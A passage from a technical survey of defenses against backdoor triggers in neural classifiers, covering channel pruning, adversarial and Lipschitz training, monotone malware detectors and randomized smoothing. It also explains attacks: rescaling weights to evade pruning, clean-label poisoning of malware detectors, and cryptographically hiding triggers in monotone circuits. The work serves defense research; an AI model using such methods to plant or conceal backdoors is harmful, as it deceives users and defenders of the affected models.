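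The threshold also works only if few channels respond to the trigger. In the layer of 64 channels, suppose eight have a norm of 2 and the rest have a norm of 1. The mean rises to 1.13 and the standard deviation to 0.33, which puts the threshold at about 2.12, so the rule removes nothing. In general, at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean. For u = 3 that is a tenth, so a trigger response spread evenly over more than a tenth of a layer's channels can't be removed completely.

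An attacker who edits the weights can evade the pruning rule even more easily. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so halving the weights that produce a channel and doubling the weights applied to it in the next layer leaves every prediction unchanged. By repeating this layer by layer, the attacker can give all the channels in each layer the same norm, so that none stands out. (In a ResNet, skip connections tie some channels together, so this works freely only inside each block.) None of the seven test attacks includes this step. The pruning rule is thus better suited to triggers introduced through poisoned data than to triggers planted by editing the weights.

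*BAN* objects on more theoretical grounds that Zheng and colleagues don't work out how the constants of the channels relate to the constant of the whole network, which is the one the theory of Lipschitz robustness uses. Pruning can't raise the product bound for the network, because deleting rows from a matrix never increases its spectral norm. But pruning may not lower the bound enough to give a useful certified radius, and it changes the margins too. The objection is fair as far as guarantees go, but it matters less for a method that only looks for outliers and is judged by its test results.

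A trigger may not make the network steep where a defender would look. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how much they had to alter a trigger before it stopped working, using ten attacks on CIFAR-10. They found that backdoors often tolerate more noise on the trigger than the network's ordinary task tolerates on its own features. The scores may therefore be nearly flat around a triggered image, with the steep part somewhere between that image and the clean one. This flatness helps defenders who search for triggers with gradients, because many patterns close to the real one also work.

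Zhu and colleagues then showed that an attacker who can only add training data can make the slope around the trigger steeper without weakening the backdoor, so the usual gradient-based searches fail to recover the trigger. In their tests, the steeper slope also did not make the attacks easier to detect by analyzing the weights. Since the attacker can choose the slope, measuring it around an image does not show whether the network has a hidden trigger.

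### Results on other networks

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested channel pruning on networks that combine a pretrained encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, with a classifier trained on top of it. The original method covers only convolutions. The paper applied it to the encoder, the classifier or both, depending on where the backdoor was, which a real defender wouldn't know. Even so, no value of u gave both a low attack success rate and high accuracy in any threat scenario. This is the most direct evidence against the method, and it comes from a common setup, since people often retrain part of a downloaded network.

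Broader comparisons suggest that such failures are not unusual. Abad and colleagues reviewed published defenses and found that over 73% had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, but only about a fifth on ImageNet. They also ran sixteen defenses, including BAN but not channel pruning. On ImageNet, only one, a method that selects clean training data, both stopped the triggers and kept accuracy high. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that defenses that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. It isn't obvious what a rule that ranks convolution channels should rank in a transformer.

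A low attack success rate can also be misleading. As *TARE* (2026) points out, a network at chance accuracy responds to the trigger no more often than to anything else, so a defense can appear to succeed by destroying the model's accuracy. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, however, some networks reached attack success rates of 100% when u was close to zero and the rule had removed nearly every channel, presumably because they assigned every input to the attacker's class.

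*TARE* tested nine defenses, including ANP, on fourteen backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. ANP prunes the neurons that damage the output most when disturbed. When it was allowed to lower accuracy by at most two points, it left an average attack success rate of 51%. Zheng and colleagues had reported 18% for the same method, after tuning it for each attack. On triggers blended into the whole image, they reported 5% for ANP, whereas the BAN paper, using ANP's default settings, reports 97%. Such large differences between tests of one method are a good reason not to rely on the 2.8% for channel pruning either.

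ANP and BAN measure sensitivity to changes in the weights, whereas a Lipschitz bound concerns changes in the image. A flat loss means that the errors hardly grow when the weights change and the images stay fixed. Neither a flat loss nor a small Lipschitz constant implies the other. For example, a network with huge margins can have a nearly flat loss and a Lipschitz constant of 200. BAN scales each neuron's weights up or down, by up to 30% on CIFAR-10, choosing the changes that do the most damage on clean images. In a backdoored network, the resulting errors are concentrated in the attacker's class, which reveals the backdoor. BAN then repairs the network by retraining it on clean images to answer correctly both with and without these changes. Over five attacks on ResNet-18, this cut the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 2.2% and accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. On a Swin transformer,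 a blended trigger still worked 26.2% of the time after the repair. Other repair methods seek flatness through sharpness-aware minimization, a form of training that looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. Flatness of this kind doesn't measure how large an input change the network can withstand, so it can't provide a certificate.

### Does smoother training keep triggers out?

If sensitivity is a sign of a trigger, training the network to be less sensitive might prevent it from learning one. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the Lipschitz constant is the length of w, so a trigger δ can move the score by at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖. A penalty on large weights therefore makes a small trigger harder to learn. But enlarging a patch from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels doubles its L2 size if each pixel changes by the same amount, so a weight vector half as long can produce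 the same change in score.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, tested this on linear classifiers and on support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries between two classes. They minimized

loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + λ × penalty on the weights

and raised β gradually from 0 to 1. The faster the loss on triggered test images fell, the more easily the classifier learned the trigger. Most of the tasks had two classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images, of which they usually poisoned 10%. Strongly penalized classifiers generally learned the trigger slowly. For the support vector machines, a strong penalty combined with a smooth boundary gave settings where accuracy on clean images stayed high and the trigger mostly failed. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings, as the linear calculation would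 suggest.

The effect was less reliable in deep networks. Cinà and colleagues started with pretrained ResNets and retrained them on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. With 5% of the images poisoned, the trigger worked 41.6% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained for 10 passes through the data, and 80.7% of the time on a ResNet-50 trained for 50 passes. Their accuracies on clean images were 95.9% and 98.8%. With 15% poisoned, the trigger worked 88.0% and 95.1% of the time, so the simpler network lost most of its advantage. These experiments varied the size of the network and the length of training, which both affect much more than the network's smoothness.

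Adversarial training targets smoothness more directly. For each training image, the program searches for the small change that most increases the loss, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that this made hidden triggers much easier to plant. The researchers put a sticker on 5% of the training images, all correctly labeled and from the attacker's target class. The sticker measured 3 by 3 pixels on the smaller images and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the adversarial changes could shift each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

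| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial changes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| Handwritten digits | Lipschitz penalty | 99.3% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz penalty | 88.2% | 0% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
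| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

A penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant helped on digits and hurt on CIFAR-10. In both cases it left accuracy under adversarial changes at zero, so it can't have made the networks very smooth. These results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of smoothness.

The result for certified training is more troubling. Weng and colleagues also used interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each neuron can take when the input changes within a limit, and trains the network to classify correctly over the whole range. On digits, 84.1% of test images had a certificate, yet the attack success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. Both can be true because the certificates covered changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, while a white sticker on a black background changes its pixels by 1.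 A defender who took the high certified accuracy as a sign of general resistance to triggers would therefore have been wrong.

Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features the network learns. Ordinary networks rely partly on faint patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can destroy. Adversarial training makes these patterns useless, so the network needs other features. A sticker that always appears with the same class and survives tiny changes is an excellent one. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) thought that robust models rely on different features and therefore more readily learn triggers that agree with the class label, and considered this a clearer explanation than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

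Adversarial training did help the defender in one way, by making Neural Cleanse work better. This method reconstructs a likely trigger by search and then trains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complex watermark from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary one. The first attack used correct labels and the second used false ones, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

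### Patches, faint patterns and labels

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the result depends on the type and size of the changes used in training. They trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of adversarial change. Against a 3 by 3 checkerboard patch, L-infinity training with smaller limits made matters worse, as Weng and colleagues had found. With a limit of 12 brightness steps, accuracy was about 80% and the trigger always worked. At 16 steps, the trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero, but accuracy fell to about 70%.

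Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, did much better on the patch. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, with an accuracy of 84.2%. Spatial training did not work well against a cartoon picture blended faintly into the whole image, but L-infinity training with a limit of only 4 steps cut that attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, with an accuracy of 87.2%.

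These results fit the explanation in terms of features. Training against one kind of change makes the network less likely to use features that the change can destroy. Small shifts in pixel positions scramble a checkerboard three pixels wide but leave a large blended picture recognizable. Small brightness changes everywhere can mask a faint picture but not a high-contrast patch. The same reasoning applies to *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which pasted patches from other training images onto each image so that the network learned to ignore pasted patches. A 4 by 4 trigger on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images succeeded about 26% of the time, and the network's accuracy was about 91%.

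Searching for the worst change also worked better than making random changes. Gao and colleagues compared spatial adversarial training with training on random spatial changes, at a similar accuracy of about 84%. The attack success rate was 45.0% with random changes and 3.0% with adversarial ones.

The trigger's shape doesn't explain everything, however. Weng and colleagues also tried a watermark on CIFAR-10, and L-infinity training raised its success rate from 84.2% to 90.9%, although it had suppressed the blended picture in the other study. One possible reason is that Weng and colleagues kept the labels correct, so an ordinary network could classify the poisoned images without the trigger, and adversarial training could make the network rely on it more. The blended attack used false labels, so an ordinary network already has to learn the trigger to fit the data, and the trigger's success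 rate can hardly rise above 98.5%.

Since a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with brightness changes of up to 2 steps. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the checkerboard patch fell from 76.7% to 55.9%, and a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time. None of these studies trained networks with a strict Lipschitz bound, such as LipNeXt, on poisoned data. It is still an open question whether such a bound makes it easier or harder for a network to learn a trigger that is too large for its certificates.

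## Requiring the output to be monotone

A Lipschitz bound excludes only triggers below a certain size, and the sizes achieved so far are small. Monotonicity can exclude triggers of any size, but only those that change the input in one direction. It suits tasks where an attacker can easily change the input in one direction but not the other, and malware detection is the standard example. Many detectors work from a list of a program's features, such as the permissions it requests and the library functions it calls. Malware authors can easily add permissions and unused code, but they can't remove the code that steals passwords without losing that function.

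Write x ≤ x′ if the program x′ has every feature that x has, and possibly more. A malware score f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

for every pair of programs. When features are numbers, such as a count of web addresses, x ≤ x′ means that no number is lower in x′ than in x. The constraint can also cover only some of the features, and then x and x′ must agree on all the others. For some features the sensible direction is the opposite one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, give the example of a detector for spam accounts on Twitter, whose score should never rise as an account gains followers, because followers cost a spammer money.

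### The guarantee

Suppose a detector flags every program whose score is at least t, and it flags x. An attacker adds a trigger to x and gets x′.

1. The trigger only adds features, so x ≤ x′.
2. The score is monotone, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ t, and the detector flags x′ too.

The proof holds for triggers of any size and regardless of how the model was trained, so it covers triggers from poisoned data as well as planted ones. It also holds for every possible program, whereas a certified radius applies to a single prediction. Chen and colleagues consider this important in security, where the programs a detector receives after deployment often differ from those in its test set.

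Monotonicity also makes ordinary testing more informative. If the detector misses malware with an added trigger, it would also miss the same malware without the trigger. A monotone detector that catches 90% of the malware in a test set will therefore catch at least 90% of it after an attacker adds any trigger. The backdoored image networks described earlier passed their tests because the tests contained no triggers, but a monotone detector can't pass its tests for that reason.

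### Triggers that remain possible

A monotone detector can still have a trigger that raises the score. Poisoned examples could teach it that an odd string means malware, and an attacker could then get a competitor's harmless app blocked by adding the string to it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, expect attackers to have less reason to do this than to hide malware. In a classifier with many classes, such a trigger can also change the label, because it can raise the score for "airplane" above the score for "cat" even if the "cat" score never falls.

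Attackers can also use a missing feature as the trigger. For example, a detector might flag a program only if it contains both password-stealing code and a common logging library. This rule is monotone, but a malware author who leaves out the library escapes detection. Renaming a component has a similar effect, because it removes one string and adds another. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) acknowledges that such removals and disguises are feasible but leaves them out of the attacks it considers.

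Finally, poisoning can make the detector worse. An attacker who puts the features of their malware into harmless training programs may teach the detector to ignore those features. Herzog and colleagues suggest that this could work against their own system. The detector would then miss the malware with or without a trigger, so testing it on similar malware would reveal the problem, but a defender without such malware might not notice.

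### Building a monotone model

In a linear model, adding a feature changes the score by that feature's weight, so the score is monotone if no weight is negative. A neural network is also monotone if no weight in any layer is negative and its activation functions, such as ReLU, never decrease as their inputs grow. Training can enforce the restriction on weights by setting any negative weight to zero after each update. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a network of this kind and then relaxes the restriction to regain accuracy. Once some weights can be negative, this argument no longer guarantees that the output is monotone.

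Restricting only the last layer to nonnegative weights does not guarantee a monotone output, because an added feature can still lower the numbers that reach that layer. Herzog and colleagues tried this restriction on DeepDrebin, a neural network for detecting Android malware. An attacker who knew the model still got all the detected malware past it, but never succeeded when every layer had nonnegative weights.

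Decision trees need a different rule. A tree applies a series of tests to the features and outputs a number, and a boosted model adds up the numbers from many trees. Incer and colleagues used XGBoost, which trains such models and can enforce monotonicity. Whenever a tree splits on a feature, XGBoost sets a bound that no result on the "feature absent" side may exceed and no result on the "feature present" side may fall below. It passes these bounds down to all later splits. This makes each tree monotone, so their sum is monotone too.

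Chen and colleagues instead check the trained model and repair it. In one example, their verifier finds that a detector of hidden cryptocurrency mining gives a website a lower score when the site runs three background threads than when it runs one. The program retrains the detector so that the one-thread score can't exceed the three-thread score, then searches for another violation, and stops when the verifier proves there are none. The method can enforce other constraints at the same time, such as a limit on how much the score can change when one feature changes. A detector for Twitter spam accounts that satisfied five constraints had a detection rate 5.4% lower than an unconstrained one, and a false positive rate 0.1% higher.

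MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues built, restricts much less of the network. It works in three steps:

1. An existing text encoder turns each feature string into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into 200 nonnegative numbers.
2. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest number that any of the program's strings produced. This is called max-pooling.
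3. A final layer with nonnegative weights, the monotone head, combines the 200 results into a score.

Suppose there were only two positions, and a program had two strings with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7). Max-pooling gives (0.9, 0.7). Adding a string with the values (0.5, 0.3) changes nothing, and adding one with (0.5, 0.8) raises the result to (0.9, 0.8). Because the small network in the first step processes each string separately, an added string can't change the other strings' values or lower the maximum at either position. That network can therefore have weights of either sign.

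A user who downloads such a model can check the signs of the final weights and confirm that the network processes each string separately. This is much easier than finding a good Lipschitz bound. The user also needs a feature extractor they can trust, because the proof assumes that adding something to the program never removes a feature from the list.

### What monotonicity costs

Incer and colleagues used more than a million Windows programs that the scanning service VirusTotal examined between 2011 and 2014. They started with thirteen categories of features from an earlier detector and assessed how easily an attacker could change each one. They kept eight categories, some only in part, and dropped those that an attacker could easily change in either direction, such as the metadata in a file's header.

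Other features needed rewriting. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packer, a tool that conceals a program's contents. An attacker who switched packers would turn one feature off and another on, so Incer and colleagues merged them into a single feature for whether the program used any packer. They also replaced counts, such as the number of files opened, with yes-or-no features for whether the count reached 2, 4, 8 and so on.

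At a false positive rate of about 1%, the ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% of malware, averaged over five test periods, while the monotone one caught 61.9%. The monotone classifier also used fewer features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the constraint.

Incer and colleagues also tried flagging a program if either the monotone classifier or the ordinary one flagged it. One such combination caught 73% of malware with about 1% false positives. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and no added trigger can reduce that share. A hidden trigger in the ordinary classifier could therefore affect only the other 17%. On its security blog, Microsoft has described monotone malware models based on this work.

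Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because harmless features can no longer count in a program's favor. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one and a few more, a monotone detector that flags the malicious app must also flag the harmless one. How often this happens depends heavily on the choice of features. By Herzog and colleagues' count, it affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses every string. Using a more sophisticated model doesn't avoid the conflict. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any detector that withstands a given set of attacks can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably processed features.

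Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on 224,965 Android apps from the Google Play store, dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labeled apps, and reported results from July 2022 onward. Five attackers each added as many as 100 code fragments from harmless apps to each piece of malware. The weakest chose fragments at random. Two others could query the detector for its score. The strongest knew the whole model and always picked the fragment that lowered the score most.

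The table shows results for the strongest attacker. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of malware that the detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Detector | Monotone | F1 without attacks | Detected malware that evades after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone head | No | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | No | 43.6% | 100% |
| TIF | No | 39.6% | 100% |
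| MalSets | Yes | 38.4% | 0% |
| Random forest | No | 38.3% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | No | 37.5% | 100% |
| Boosted trees, adapted from Incer and colleagues | Yes | 23.9% | 0% |
| Linear model with nonnegative weights | Yes | 23.6% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin with nonnegative weights | Yes | 13.1% | 0% |

None of the five attackers evaded MalSets. The proof already guarantees this, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The F1 score without attacks is more informative. It is 14.5 points higher than that of the best earlier monotone detector and higher than that of ten of the twelve detectors in the comparison.

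Part of this lead comes from MalSets having a higher F1 before the constraint. The monotone head lowers its F1 by 9.7 points, or 20.2%. The constraint lowers the linear model's F1 by 6.9 points, or 22.8%, about the same proportion. The boosted trees lose 37.2% and DeepDrebin loses 64.9%. The text encoder doesn't seem to be essential. A version with max-pooling, a monotone head and a fixed list of 100,000 features reached 40.5%, although its confidence estimates were less reliable.

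All five attacks take place after training and none involves a backdoor, so applying the result to hidden triggers is an inference from the proof. That inference is safe for added triggers meant to lower the score, because the proof concerns only the finished model. The experiments don't show how much accuracy a monotone detector would keep if someone had poisoned its training data.

### A backdoor in malware detectors

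*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates an attack that monotonicity would have to stop. Security companies train malware detectors on files submitted by the public and labeled by existing antivirus programs. The attacker submits harmless files that contain a trigger, and the antivirus programs correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on these files may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware so that the detector will label it harmless.

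Severi and colleagues chose the trigger with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a model toward one answer or the other. Their Android trigger consists of 30 features drawn from the permissions and hardware components that an app declares. The trigger could only add features, each of which takes one extra line in a file. When 2% of the training apps carried the trigger, a linear detector caught on average only 42.9% of the triggered malware that a clean detector would have caught.

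The trigger only adds its 30 features, so it couldn't lower the score of a monotone detector. The linear detector responds to the trigger because the weights of the added features sum to a negative number, which can't happen when all weights are nonnegative. The poisoned apps could still push the weights of those permissions down to zero. If the permissions had been useful evidence of malware, the detector would get worse, but an ordinary test could reveal the decline.

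The Windows trigger is more complicated. It sets 17 fields of a program file to fixed values, which fall into two groups:

- **Nine counts and sizes**, such as the file size, the number of web addresses and the number of writable sections. An attacker can usually increase these by adding material. One version of the trigger requires 279 web addresses and a size of 1,202,385 bytes.
- **Eight header fields**, which are seven version numbers and a timestamp. An attacker can overwrite these with higher or lower values.

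Monotonicity works well for the first group. A monotone score can't drop when the number of web addresses rises to exactly 279, because no increase can lower it. The attacker also has trouble decreasing these numbers. When the researchers' tool failed to insert the trigger, the file was already too large in more than 90% of cases. The exception is a count of registry entries, which one version of the trigger sets to zero. That would require removing entries from any file that had some.

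Neither direction of the constraint is safe for the header fields. The attacker can choose an earlier date if the score can never fall as the timestamp increases, or a later date if it can never rise. The defender therefore has to leave these fields out, as Incer and colleagues did. This restriction matters because, with 1% of the training files poisoned, one trigger made only from the 17 fields left a tree-based detector catching 56% of the malware it would otherwise have caught.

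Adding bytes to a file can lower some features, such as the share of its bytes that are zeros. A detector that uses such features isn't protected against additions to the file, even if its score is monotone in every feature.

Researchers are still improving the attack. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies which values to give the trigger's features, and *RAMP* (2026) studies which samples to poison. The proof holds whatever values and samples the attacker chooses, as long as the trigger only increases features in which the score is monotone.

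### When the constraint is empty

A model can satisfy the definition of monotonicity and still allow any trigger. This happens when no valid input is an addition to another one. Suppose a model receives one of three symbols, A, B or C, as three bits:

A = 100, B = 010, C = 001.

This is called one-hot encoding because exactly one bit is on. Changing A to B turns one bit on and another off, so neither input is an addition to the other. The same is true of every pair of different valid inputs, so monotonicity doesn't constrain how their scores compare. For example, a linear model with the weights 1, 0 and 1 flags A and C but not B. It is monotone because none of its weights are negative, but an attacker can still lower the score from 1 to 0 by replacing A with B. Language models receive each token in this form, so requiring monotonicity in those bits would exclude nothing.

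The constraint also stops restricting what the model can compute if the model receives every bit together with its opposite. Suppose three bits indicate, in order, whether a program contains malicious code, uses a logging library, and carries the trigger. A backdoored detector flags a program if the first bit is on and the third is off. It flags 100 but not 101, so it isn't monotone in the three bits. With the opposites as additional inputs, the same detector is monotone, because it flags a program when the first bit and the opposite of the third are both on.

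| Program | Three bits | Bits followed by their opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 100 | 100 011 |
| Malware with the trigger | 101 | 101 010 |

With six bits, the detector can use the rule "flag the program if the first and sixth bits are both on". This rule is monotone. As a linear model, it has a weight of 1 on those two bits, zero on the rest and a threshold of 2. The detector still flags the malware and passes the malware with the trigger. Adding the trigger turns the third bit on and the sixth bit off, so it no longer counts as an addition. The same method works for any function of any number of bits, because the model can use a bit's opposite instead of negating the bit.

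Both examples arise because every valid input has the same number of bits on. One-hot inputs always have one, and the doubled inputs always have three of six. Turning on more bits can't change one valid input into another, so a claim that a model is monotone means little without a list of its inputs and the directions in which an attacker can move them. Using an opposite is fine on its own. For example, Incer and colleagues include a feature for lacking a given trusted signature, because an attacker can easily remove a signature but can't forge one.

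### Hiding a trigger in a monotone circuit

Results in cryptography suggest that a trigger in a monotone model can be hard to find, despite the model's simple form. A monotone circuit is a network of AND and OR gates with no NOT gates. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method can usually find an input that produces a given output. Goldreich and Izsak (2012), in *Monotone Circuits*, prove that if one-way functions exist, some of them have small monotone circuits.

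The proof starts with any one-way function F on n bits and changes it as follows:

- If exactly half of the input bits are on, the new function gives the same output as F.
- If fewer are on, every output bit is 0.
- If more are on, every output bit is 1.

The new function is monotone because two different inputs with half their bits on are never comparable. Goldreich and Izsak use a theorem by Berkowitz to build it without NOT gates. If an input has exactly k bits on, a given bit is off if and only if at least k of the others are on. A circuit can count those bits with AND and OR gates alone. In the example with A, B and C, "not A" is the same as "B or C".

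Only about 8% of 100-bit inputs have exactly half their bits on, so the new function is hard to invert only on those inputs. Applying the function to many separate blocks of input fixes this. With 100 blocks, someone who could invert only the other 92% of inputs would succeed on every block about once in 4,000 attempts.

The same construction can hide a trigger. Suppose a model receives every bit together with its opposite, so that exactly half of its input bits are on for any input. An attacker picks a secret input s, computes y = F(s) and builds into the model a test for whether F(x) = y. By Berkowitz's theorem, this test has a small monotone circuit. Anyone who reads the circuit can see y, but finding an input that passes the test requires inverting F. The model can respond to the trigger by raising or lowering its score, and the absence of NOT gates doesn't help a defender find the trigger.

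If adding to a program can only switch features on, no added trigger can lower a monotone circuit's score, even if cryptography hides how the circuit works. For triggers that raise the score, a defender can find the highest score any of them could produce by switching on every feature an attacker could add and computing the score once. If that score is below the threshold, no added trigger can get the program flagged. Otherwise, finding a small trigger may still be very hard.

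Goldreich and Izsak also prove that a monotone function can't be a pseudorandom generator, though an ordinary function can. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random input into a longer output that no efficient test can tell from random bits. If all the output bits of a monotone function are close to balanced, each depends noticeably on at least one input bit. Since there are more output bits than input bits, two of them must depend noticeably on the same input bit. Monotonicity then makes those two outputs agree slightly more often than random bits would.

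This is little help in finding hidden triggers. A detector usually produces a single score, while the proof requires more output bits than input bits. The guaranteed departure from randomness is only about 1/n² for n input bits, or one in a million for 1,000 bits. The proof also assumes that every combination of input bits is equally likely, which is never true when the model receives each bit together with its opposite. On those inputs, a monotone circuit can compute any function, including a pseudorandom generator.

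## Averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input

Randomized smoothing works on a finished network of any size or design, including one downloaded from a stranger, whereas a Lipschitz bound or a monotone output has to be built into the network. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority vote. The certificate applies to that majority vote, and the user can compute it without seeing the network's weights.

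### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use Gaussian noise, which shifts every value in the image by its own random amount. The standard deviation σ sets the typical size of the shifts. To certify one image, the user does the following:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, say "cat".
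2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it answers "cat". The copies have to be new because the count would be biased if the same copies had also chosen the class.
3. Calculate from the count a share p such that, with 99.9% confidence, the network answers "cat" on at least that share of all possible noisy copies.
4. If p is above one half, report "cat" with a certified radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

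Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the distribution lies below the point that many standard deviations above the mean. Suppose σ is 0.5 and "cat" gets 90,300 of the 100,000 votes. Then p is about 0.9 and the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This radius covers the single pixel changed by 75/255, a change of size 0.51, but not the 3 by 3 patch, a change of size 2.6.

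### Why the vote can't change quickly

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and adding a trigger shifts the whole cloud by the trigger's length. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the network receives mostly the same kinds of images and its predictions must be mostly the same.

The proof finds the network for which the shift does the most damage. The user knows only that the network answers "cat" on a share p of the clean cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst such network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the trigger, with all the other answers on the side toward which the trigger moves the cloud. After a trigger of size s, this network still answers "cat" on a share

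Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the single changed pixel reduces the share to Φ(1.28 − 1.02), or about 60%, so "cat" still wins. The share stays above one half exactly when s is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the worst network could have produced the same shares.

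The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, because the noise has standard deviation σ along the trigger's direction however many pixels there are. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, some 43 times the radius of 0.64, but nearly all of it is perpendicular to the trigger.

### The same radius as a Lipschitz bound

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the same result from a Lipschitz constant. Let q(x) be the exact share of noisy copies of x on which the network answers "cat". They show that Φ⁻¹(q(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network. At a given share q, the share changes fastest when the "cat" region has a flat boundary. The slope of the share is then the height of the normal curve at Φ⁻¹(q), divided by σ. Applying Φ⁻¹ divides this slope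 by the same height, leaving 1/σ. "Cat" loses its majority when Φ⁻¹(q(x)) falls to zero, which requires a change to x of at least σ × Φ⁻¹(q(x)).

The transformation makes the radius much larger. A simpler lemma in the same paper limits the slope of the share itself to about 0.8/σ, which gives a radius of only 0.25 at q = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Even a unanimous vote would give no more than 0.31 at the same σ.

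Averaging can thus give a backdoored network with a Lipschitz constant of 200 a score with a constant of 2, without changing its weights. As with 1-Lipschitz networks, the small constant does not rule out any trigger by itself. For example, if the network answers "cat" on 51% of the noisy copies, the certified radius is close to zero.

### How many votes a large radius takes

Even if all 100,000 votes are for "cat", the true share could be slightly below 1. If it were below 0.99993, the chance of a unanimous vote would be less than one in a thousand, so 0.99993 is the highest p the user can claim with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. Covering the patch therefore requires σ of at least 2.6/3.8, or about 0.68, and at that noise level the vote must be unanimous.

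| Proven share p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Radius at σ = 0.5 | σ needed to cover the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 10.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 2.03 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | 1.91 | 0.68 |

More votes barely increase the radius that can be certified. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and one of 5σ takes about 24 million. Certifying an image with 100,000 votes took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card of the time. Brau and colleagues name two drawbacks of smoothing: this computation and the fact that the guarantee is only probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, a user who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten false certificates. Users should also generate the noise themselves, since the proof assumes that nobody designed the network around the particular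 noise it will receive.

A user who needs only a prediction, without a radius, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the program gave no answer on 12% of images. An attacker can make this happen more often by changing images so that the vote is nearly tied.

### What the noise does to accuracy

Noise at σ = 0.68 typically shifts each value by about two-thirds of the range from black to full brightness, so it destroys much of the detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog. An ordinary network loses even more accuracy than the missing detail would explain, because it was not trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, and found that certified accuracy fell when the noise in training differed from the noise in the vote. This training only helps the network tolerate noise. Protection against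 poisoned data requires a different scheme with noise in the training set.

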